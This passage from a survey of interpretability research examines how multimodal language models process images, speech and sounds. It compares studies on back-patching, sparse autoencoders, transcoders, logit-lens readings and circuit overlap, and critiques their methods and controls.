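Since the two circuits differ in function only at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the accuracy gap. For each image token, they found the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose with depth, at different rates in the three models. By the time it was high, the model had already moved much of the information from the image tokens to later positions, so in their account the resemblance to text comes too late to be of much use.

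This suggested a fix called back-patching. The researchers ran each image prompt once and saved the image tokens' states from a later layer. They then ran the prompt again and inserted these states at an earlier layer. With the best pair of layers for each model and task, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap with text accuracy. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about images, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

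The gains were uneven. In Pixtral, sentiment accuracy rose by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain across the 15 combinations of model and task. Factual recall rose by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, even though Pixtral scored 83% on text and 45% on images for that task. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising a person or landmark may need better processing at the question tokens as well.

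Back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, which gives them extra processing. To test whether this alone explains the gains, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too. Accuracy on text rose less than accuracy on images in roughly 79% of cases. This control is weaker than it looks, because several text tasks left little room to improve. Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 were already 99% accurate on typed arithmetic. On factual recall, where they had more room, the control did better in over half of the layer settings. But Pixtral had plenty of room on typed arithmetic, so lack of room can't explain every case.

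The choice of layers is another weakness. The researchers tried many pairs and reported the best one for each task, which tends to inflate the gain if they used the same prompts to choose the pair and measure the gain. The best layers also don't always fit the explanation. In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the best settings for arithmetic and factual recall took the states from layer 11, which is not a late layer.

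*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such searches. It reports back-patching on text questions that require two steps of reasoning, with states from a different prompt as the control. In the first run, copying from layer 16 to layer 13 gave 36.7% accuracy against 29.0% for the control, while copying from layer 19 to layer 10 made little difference. In the second run, the 19-to-10 pair had the clearer advantage, at 40.0% against 31.2%, but in the third it had none. These differences between runs were about as large as the average gain for images, although that average covers many tasks and is probably more stable. The same control would be useful for images, because if late states from an unrelated picture helped as much, resemblance to the matching text couldn't explain the gain.

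### Do image tokens really become text-like late?

*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also reports late alignment, but with a different method. Researchers trained only the adapter, leaving the image encoder and the language model unchanged. They then tried to describe the image tokens with sparse autoencoders made for the language model. The image tokens matched precise text features only in the middle-to-late layers.

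Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this with more language models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. In two sizes of Gemma 2, image tokens again fitted the text features only near the last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did not fit at any layer. The dictionary reconstructed them badly throughout and needed many more active features than for text. Late alignment therefore does not happen in every model, and a model can apparently answer questions about images without its image tokens ever fitting its text features.

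Kravets and colleagues then trained the adapter with a penalty for image tokens that the text dictionary couldn't reconstruct. With this penalty, image tokens fitted the text features from the first layer in both model families. The smallest model became slightly worse at standard tests overall, but the Llama model improved on most of them. So a language model can take in images through its text features with little loss in test performance, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this.

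They also tested whether text features could change what the model described. In 100 photographs, they selected the image tokens covering one object and subtracted that object's text feature, or added the feature for another object. In a Gemma 2 model with DINOv2 as its image encoder and ordinary training, removal failed in 88 cases and replacement in 97. With the penalty, removal failed in 4 and replacement in 13. In one successful replacement, the model described a cat on a couch as a dog on a couch. With CLIP as the encoder, most attempts failed even with the penalty, probably because CLIP's vectors don't keep information about an object in the patches that show it. The failures under ordinary training are consistent with Rajaram and colleagues' finding that steering vectors from text didn't work on image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT.

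In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods make image tokens look less text-like than they are, because those methods compare each image token with single vocabulary entries or with text at the same layer. Krojer and colleagues instead ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the states of words in context from eight layers. They then searched all eight layers for the stored states most similar to each image token. For example, a patch showing a clock tower matched "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

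On average across 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens had at least one suitable word among their five nearest neighbours. With the logit lens, the figure was 24%. The criterion is fairly lenient, because the judge, GPT-5, also accepted words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the picture.

Image tokens from the earliest layers were usually closest to text from the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16. This may be because the image encoder has already done the equivalent of the early work on text, such as joining fragments into words, so image tokens enter the first layer in a format that text reaches only several layers later. If so, comparing the two at the same layer would miss the resemblance, and part of the apparent late alignment would come from text states moving towards the image states.

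*Process then Retrieve* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that image tokens change very little from layer to layer while text tokens sometimes change a lot. The image tokens also attend mainly to one another. But if the small changes in image tokens didn't matter, back-patching, which copies late states into early layers, should have little effect. Its gains suggest that some of these changes do matter, unless the gains come from the choice of layers.

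An image token could also be nearest to the right word and still lie far outside the region where text states normally occur. This may explain why Krojer and colleagues found suitable words for image tokens in models based on Llama 3, while Kravets and colleagues found that image tokens in a closely related model never fitted its text features. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

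*Through the LENS* (2026) divides a model's states into small neighbourhoods and counts those that contain both image and text tokens. In LLaVA, the share of mixed neighbourhoods rose from 0% at layer 8 to 5.7% at layer 29. In a second model, it fell from 5.7% at layer 9 to 0.7% at layer 18, then rose to 1.5% at layer 27. The depth at which images and text mix thus depends on the model. At every reported layer in both models, at least 94% of neighbourhoods were not mixed.

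### Following a picture through Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues traced features in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of one of the models above. They trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers on ordinary text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Features that respond to both how a thing looks and what it means appeared only from about layer 20. In earlier layers, most features were specific to one modality.

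One graph shows how this works for a photograph of Mars and the unfinished sentence "This is the planet". Early features respond to the look of planets in general and activate more specific ones. These lead to a feature that represents both the appearance of Mars and the word "Mars", and this feature has the largest effect on the answer.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) places a similar transition in LLaVA 1.5 7B at about the same depth. It separates information that only the image provides from information that only the language side provides. The language side dominated from layer 20 of 32 onwards in all six tasks, and accounted for over 93% of the information in tasks such as comparing or locating objects. According to the paper, the image contributes the objects and their properties early on, and the model then works out the answer in language.

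In Gemma, the earlier visual features also have their own associations. The photograph of Mars activated a feature for space shuttles, although neither the picture nor the text contained one. A photograph of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. Yang and colleagues take both as evidence of a separate visual space inside the language model. The space shuttle is weak evidence, because planets and spacecraft also appear together in text. Another feature responded to pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which don't look much alike but all have "sea" in their names, so language seems to have shaped this group.

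A picture of an incomplete sum, 1 + 2, gave mixed results as well. Some middle-layer features responded to the shape of the numeral 3, which is the answer, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model did part of the calculation visually. But they also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers, and they suspect that the addition itself happens there, in a non-visual format. They acknowledge that it's hard to tell whether a visual feature helps calculate the result or only represents it. The graph also had low-layer number features that linked images and meaning, so layer 20 is not a strict boundary for simple content.

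When researchers showed the model a hand with six fingers, it answered "5". The graph contained a direct path from a visual feature for hands to the number five, and the researchers found no feature for six objects. The model seems to have relied on what hands usually look like instead of counting.

To test the Mars circuit, the researchers suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated the ones they had found using a photograph of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the visual features affect the answer, but it doesn't show that images and text share features, because both sets of features came from photographs and both prompts used the same words. To show that, researchers would have to take features for Earth found in text and insert them at the image tokens, as in the proposed picture version of the antonym experiment.

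The study covers one model and relies on hand-labelled circuits. It reports individual cases with little quantitative evaluation, and does not count how many features are joint at each layer. The researchers also often saw many nearly identical visual features in the same graph, which they attribute partly to using a separate transcoder for each layer.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, ran further tests on the same model. They used transcoders to find the image patches that contributed most to a word in a caption. Removing those patches made the word less likely, and the effect was larger than for patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. They then paired pictures with questions that don't depend on them, such as what the capital of France is. Removing the highest-ranked patches had almost no effect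 on the answers, and the graphs showed hardly any links from the image to the answer. Transcoders therefore don't find visual pathways just because an image is present. But these tests don't show whether the pathways use the same features as text.

### Two results that suggest more sharing

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports overlap between image and text features in LLaVA 1.5, but its image features came from the model's written replies, not from the image tokens. The researchers showed LLaVA a picture, asked for a description that didn't name the object, and recorded the features active in its reply. For the text features, they asked a question such as "What is a clock?" without a picture. The overlap therefore may not contradict the evidence for separate parts.

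Both sets of features therefore came from the model writing about the same kind of object, so some overlap is expected even if the image tokens share no features with text. The result still suggests that information from a picture ends up in features that text also uses, which is consistent with the interchangeable components at the last token.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, with 4,703 of 6,312 important neurons (74.5%) shared between Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which takes in images, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which takes only text. For four other pairs of models, the share was between 48% and 72%.

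This figure compares two models rather than two kinds of input to one model. Both Qwen models come from the same family of language models, so much of the overlap could come from their common origin. Both inputs also included written maths. The text model received written maths problems with its own worked solutions, and the vision-language model received geometry problems with a diagram, the written question and a written solution. A neuron that matters for any written mathematics would therefore count as shared.

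Cui and colleagues also define "neuron" more broadly, as a single row or column of a weight matrix, including the attention matrices. Most of the shared neurons are in the matrices that produce attention keys, which help determine how much attention each token gets. The 74.5% therefore can't be compared directly with the 18% for heads and MLP neurons.

Removing the shared neurons reduced the accuracy of three vision-language models to zero, while removing equally many random neurons did much less damage. Cui and colleagues argue from this that the shared neurons are essential for reasoning. But accuracy also fell to zero on a test made up entirely of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give some right answers. The models had probably stopped producing usable answers, so these neurons may be necessary for almost anything the models do.

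To measure what a model shares between text and images, researchers need to give it the same problem in both forms. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic task comes close, since the image contains only a written calculation. Even so, the components that processed the calculation as text hardly overlapped with those that processed it as an image.

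## Speech and sound: passing through text and back

Some speech language models both take in and produce speech, so researchers can look for all three stages in them, which they can't do in most vision-language models. Speech, unlike a photograph, also has an exact transcript, so researchers can check word by word whether a model's middle layers contain the text of a recording. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) ran this check in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* and found a pattern much like the one for languages.

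### Three stages for speech

The models in the study receive speech as discrete tokens from a codebook of 500 entries. Speech and text tokens share a vocabulary, so the models can predict either kind.

Some of the training data switches between speech and text within a sentence. A model might receive "the monkey climbed" as text, the next few words as speech tokens, and "tree" as text again. Each word appears as either speech or text, never both. The model is trained only to predict the next token, with no separate transcription task.

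Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens while a model based on Llama 3.2 3B processed speech, and added up the probabilities of speech tokens and text tokens separately at each layer. Speech tokens had most of the probability in layers 0–2, text tokens in layers 3–25, and speech tokens again in layers 26–28. When the input was text, text tokens had more probability than speech tokens in every layer.

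The text vocabulary is much larger than the speech vocabulary, so even a meaningless state might put most of its probability on text. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the 200 most likely tokens, but a meaningless state could produce that result too. A more informative test is whether the text in the middle layers matches what the speaker said.

### Finding the spoken word

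For this, the researchers used 282 short prompts in synthesised speech, such as "The capital of France is", and decoded the states in three ways:

- The logit lens finds only information that is in the format the model uses for output.
- The latent lens, adapted from the method that Krojer and colleagues used on images, looks for the written words whose states at the same layer, averaged over many ordinary texts, are most similar to the speech state.
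- A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to name the word from the state. Sternberg and colleagues trained the probes on five million speech positions with known words. A probe can find information that is not in a text format at all.

The researchers counted a word as recovered if it ranked in the top ten at any of its speech tokens in any layer. This criterion is generous because the median word spans six speech tokens, which gives well over a hundred top-ten lists across the layers, and common words would often appear in one of them by chance. As a control, the researchers scored 20 other words of similar frequency for each spoken word in the same way.

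| Method | Spoken word recovered, synthesised prompts | Spoken word recovered, natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% (control words: 14.8%) | 40.3% (control words: 6.3%) |
| Linear probe | 87.7% (control words: 9.3%) | 89.4% (control words: 8.2%) |

The control words also scored much lower with the logit lens. The natural speech came from 2,100 recordings in seven collections, so the effect doesn't depend on clear synthetic voices. The probe's high scores are the weakest evidence that a model represents speech as text, because it could represent which word it has heard purely as a pattern of sound.

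The effect remains under stricter counting, but the figures are lower. When only the last speech token of each word was counted, the logit lens recovered 33.9% of words. The signal is usually brief. In 82% of the cases where a word reached the top ten at some layer, it was there at no more than two of its positions.

The text also seems to build up as the speaker talks. The logit lens first shows "Pakistan" as "pack" and "kingdom" as "king", much as text models merge the fragments "L", "ay" and "la" into "Layla". Sometimes the result is wrong, as when "lime" comes out as "line".

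"Pack" is unrelated in meaning to "Pakistan", so the model's state at that point must reflect the form of a word rather than a neutral concept. In this respect, speech behaves more like a second script for the same language, as with Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters, than like a second language. The model apparently turns the sounds into something close to written words, and can then use what it has learned about text.

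The middle layers also contain likely continuations. "London" appears after "The capital of the United Kingdom is", although the word isn't spoken. The logit lens found the right answer for 41.6% of the prompts. The transcription didn't consistently come before the prediction, so the model doesn't seem to finish transcribing the speech before predicting what comes next.

### Training that produces the detour through text

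Sternberg and colleagues also trained their own versions of Llama from different starting points and on different data. The table gives the share of spoken words that the logit lens recovered in the top ten.

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained text model | One third mixed sequences | 48.75% |
| Pretrained text model | Two thirds mixed sequences | 49.06% |
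| Pretrained text model | Five sixths mixed sequences | 2.66% |
| Pretrained text model | Separate speech and text, no mixed sequences | 3.75% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech only | 0.16% |
| Random weights | One third mixed sequences | 2.19% |
| Random weights | Separate speech and text, no mixed sequences | 5.78% |

A readable transcription therefore requires both pretraining on text and training on sequences that mix text with speech. Mixed sequences train the model to connect the two, because the spoken part of a sentence helps to predict the written part. Pretraining on text appears to make text the dominant format, just as mostly English training data makes English dominant in Llama 2.

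The other models may still have a shared middle stage despite their low figures. This comparison used only the logit lens, which can miss a shared format that isn't close to any written word, like the one that translations share in BLOOM.

The drop at five sixths mixed data is odd. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so many mixed sequences may change the training distribution too much, or leave the model with too little pure speech and pure text. They report only one model for each setting, so the drop could also be due to chance variation between training runs. The run doesn't seem to have failed outright, because they say all their models performed as expected on standard speech tests. If so, a model can learn to handle speech without a transcription that the logit lens can detect.

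These results don't show that the models use the transcription. Across all the models tested, those from which more words could be recovered were better at preferring true spoken statements ("The color of a banana is yellow") to false ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But a model pretrained on text has also learned more facts, which could explain the correlation. The researchers didn't intervene on the transcription, and they acknowledge that their methods show what information is available, not how the model uses it. A direct test would replace the model's state for a spoken "France" with its state for the written word "Japan" and check whether the spoken answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo".

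### Speech that arrives partly translated

In models with a speech encoder, some of this conversion happens before the language model's first layer. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found the nearest vocabulary token for each vector that the adapter passes to the language model.

In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use Whisper as their encoder, these tokens often reflected the meaning of the speech in English. For a French sentence about someone who died in Osaka on Tuesday, the tokens included "die" and "Sunday". In Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, the tokens more often spelled out the sound in English fragments, such as "es", "PO" and "base" for the French word "possible". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the encoders' training. Whisper learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, whereas Phi-4's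 encoder learned only to transcribe.

Their method could interpret at most about half the words, and it counted a match in sound if more than half of a word's sounds appeared in the right order. Even so, the results suggest that the language model may not be responsible for every sign of English or text in its early layers. Sternberg and colleagues' models are a cleaner test, because their speech tokens don't come from a network trained to transcribe or translate.

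### Similar states, different answers

Models with speech encoders often answer spoken questions less accurately than written ones, although they should do about as well on both if they turn speech into text internally. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave four of these models the same questions in both forms. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni was 72.7% accurate on text and 59.9% on speech. Most of the gap came from one task, which requires following a chain of statements about who is telling the truth. In a separate run, accuracy on that task was 89.6% for text and 52.0% for speech.

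Hsu and colleagues compared the states by matching the speech to the text tokens of the same question and calculating centred kernel alignment across the positions. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text became similar in the middle layers, roughly layers 10–21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The similarity was higher than when the researchers shuffled the text positions. But in a separate analysis that compared speech with the text of other questions of the same kind, only one of the four combinations of model and test met all their criteria, so some of the similarity may reflect the type of question.

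They then followed the answer through the layers. At each layer, they calculated

margin = (probability of the correct answer) − (probability of the best wrong answer)

considering only the possible answers. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 of 1,000 questions correctly from text but not from speech. For these, the text margin in layers 23–28 was higher than the speech margin by an average of 0.135. For the 107 questions that it answered correctly only from speech, the speech margin was higher by 0.230. The two versions of a question thus had similar states in the middle layers and led to different answers near the output.

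This doesn't prove that the problem starts in the late layers. The researchers grouped the questions by the model's eventual answers, so the groups would almost inevitably differ near the output. The problem could also begin earlier, in a form that the readings don't detect.

A small difference in the state can be enough to change the answer. In an invented example, a written question produces a state with a strength of 10 along a direction for the topic and 1 along a direction that decides between "yes" and "no". The spoken version produces 10 and −1. The cosine similarity between them is

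(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

but a later layer that reads only the second direction would give opposite answers. Centred kernel alignment has a similar weakness, because the directions along which states vary most dominate the score. It also ignores rotation, so speech states could score perfectly while pointing in directions that the later layers don't read.

Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of middle layers with similar representations of speech and text, and it scored 43 points lower on speech than on text in a test of general knowledge. On the reasoning problems the gap was only 2 points, so weak alignment doesn't reliably predict worse answers to speech.

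In Qwen2.5-Omni, Hsu and colleagues also made the late attention heads concentrate on fewer speech tokens. This increased the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, whichever one was correct. The experiment shows that late attention affects how strongly the model favors an answer, but it doesn't show how to make the model more accurate.

### Circuits for spoken and written sentences

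Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, compared the components themselves, using the circuit method that Nikankin and colleagues had applied to images. They studied Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The models received a spoken or written sentence, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font", and chose between two answers to a question about it. The overlaps below are corrected for chance, as they were for images.

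| Part of the prompt | Speech and text | Images and text, from Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the sentence or image) | About 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio, over 0.40 in Ultravox | Close to 0 |
| Question | 0.54–0.68 | 0.12 |
| Last token | 0.66–0.89 | 0.38 |

Speech appears to share far more components with text than images do, but part of the difference may come from the method. Cho and colleagues used speech and text circuits of equal size, whereas the image circuits were on average twice as large as the text circuits, which limits how much they can overlap. The models and tasks also differ.

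When the researchers swapped the two sets of components, those at the question and the last token worked almost as well as the originals, but those at the sentence did little better than random ones. The same happened with images, and the result seems to hold even for Ultravox, where speech and text share many of these components. So the amount of overlap doesn't determine whether the two sets are interchangeable.

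Cho and colleagues also gave the models speech and text that contradicted each other, and both models tended to follow the text. Copying the speech tokens' late states back into earlier layers raised the average share of answers that followed the speech from 0.35 to 0.46. The models had therefore processed the speech even when they answered from the text.

Speech also carries information that no transcript contains. Hsu and colleagues ran a further test in which stress, intonation or emotion can matter. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone, and MiniCPM-o scored 27 points higher. Some of the advantage came from how the models formatted their answers. If the rest came from the voice, these models don't reduce speech to plain text, even if they process the words much as they process text.

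### Returning to sound

The clearest evidence about the output stage comes from a model that reads text aloud. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3. Its 24-layer language model receives text and generates 25 speech tokens per second of sound. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at several layers and found the 20 positions where each feature was most active. They classified a feature as audio if at least 80% of these positions were speech tokens, as text if at most 20% were, and otherwise as mixed.

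| Layer | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 76.1% | Not given |
| 20 | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (last) | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Mixed features were most common at layer 12, where they made up 47.3%. The shift from mixed to audio features roughly matches what the three-stage account predicts for a model that produces speech. However, speech tokens probably far outnumber text tokens, so a feature with no preference would often count as audio. The change between layers is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

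Mixed features, which fire on both text and speech, are also weak evidence of shared meaning. One responds to the same sequence of sounds in both, but others may fire on both for unrelated reasons. The researchers had Gemini label the features at layer 20 and then tested the labels on new examples. The labels for mixed features did only slightly better than chance.

The last layer is harder to explain, because 83.1% of its features are text features even though the model has to choose a speech token there. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the state moves back towards a format tied to the text vocabulary. In Sternberg and colleagues' models, by contrast, the last layers return to speech tokens.

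Intervening on the late audio features changes the sound. Strengthening a laughter feature at layer 20 raised the measured probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Another feature changed whether the voice sounded male or female, and a third changed how long the same text took to speak, between 2.75 and 10.57 seconds. Like the late features that control the output language in text models, these features change how the model expresses something, mostly without changing the content. But a text-to-speech model receives the words as input, so the study provides little evidence about how models understand speech.

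### The same language in speech and in writing

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons to identify a language in speech and in text. They gave two models speech and text in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese to translate into English. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished it from the others, once for speech and once for text, and compared the two lists.

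| Model | Neurons on both a speech list and a text list | Same measure for random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 5–7% | 14–15% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 45–47% | 14–16% |

In Qwen2-Audio, lists overlapped only if they were for the same language. French speech, for example, shared neurons with French text but not with Spanish text. In SeamlessM4T, a translation model from Meta, the lists overlapped less than random sets of neurons from the same layers would, so the model seems to use largely separate neurons to recognise spoken and written French. Nakai and colleagues suggest that the speech encoders explain the difference. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, which was trained to turn speech into text, while SeamlessM4T's was pretrained on speech alone.

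The neurons that control the output language behaved differently. Nakai and colleagues found these neurons while the models transcribed speech, then set them to their typical values for another language while the models repeated written text. In SeamlessM4T, neurons for German changed 95.6% of a Chinese transcription to Latin script and 59.0% of repeated Chinese text. Random neurons had almost no effect. On average, the effect on repeated text was 0.49 times the effect on transcription with neurons selected at the eleventh output token, and 0.36 times with neurons selected at the sixth.

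This is causal evidence that control over the output language is partly shared between speech and text. Some sharing is unsurprising, though, because both tasks end in written text. The experiment doesn't cover spoken output. The intervention also damaged the text. In a manual check of German and Chinese outputs, half of the altered transcriptions ended in repetition.

Qwen2-Audio shared more neurons for recognising a language than the other model did, but its neurons for controlling which language it produces transferred less well. Using these control neurons to switch from Chinese or Japanese to German or French generally worked no better than using random neurons. With only two models and one synthetic voice tested, it is too early to say which pattern is more typical.

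### Sounds without a transcript

A dog's bark has no transcript. It could reasonably be described as "dog", "barking" or "an animal outside", but none of these descriptions matches the sound part by part, as a transcript matches speech. A model has to recognise the sound, much as it has to recognise what is in a photograph, because it can't simply convert the recording into text that it has learned to handle.

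Decoding suggests that models do represent such sounds close to descriptions of them. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) reports that audio states in Step-Audio 2 mini, a speech and sound model, are closest to phrases such as "birds chirping". But a search for the closest phrase always returns some text, so it can't show that the model describes the sound in words. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding "frog" and subtracting "dog" changed SALMONN's answers about a bark, which is better evidence that related words can affect how a model handles a sound.

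Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, traced where information from a recording enters the text part of a prompt. They replaced the recording with silence, then restored the original states of the text tokens one layer at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. One of their four tasks was naming an animal from its sound. In the Qwen audio models, restoring the text tokens had almost no effect until about layer 18. In the DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and levelled off after layer 15. So the depth at which a sound reaches the text tokens depends on the model. However, the method copies whole states and does not identify the features or components involved.

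*AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find nameable features in Qwen2-Audio, training them on over 100,000 clips of general sounds and about 10,000 of emotional speech. Human experts rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average. But the interventions cover only emotion and gender in speech, and the paper doesn't test whether text activates the same features, so a feature for barking could be the model's feature for the word "dog" or a separate one.

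There is even less evidence about circuits. Cho and colleagues studied only the literal content of speech, not tone, emotion or non-speech sounds. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes itself as the first large-scale circuit study of speech encoders, and all its tasks use speech. None of these studies compares the circuits for a bark and the word "dog", which would be the closest equivalent to comparing those for "small" and "petit".
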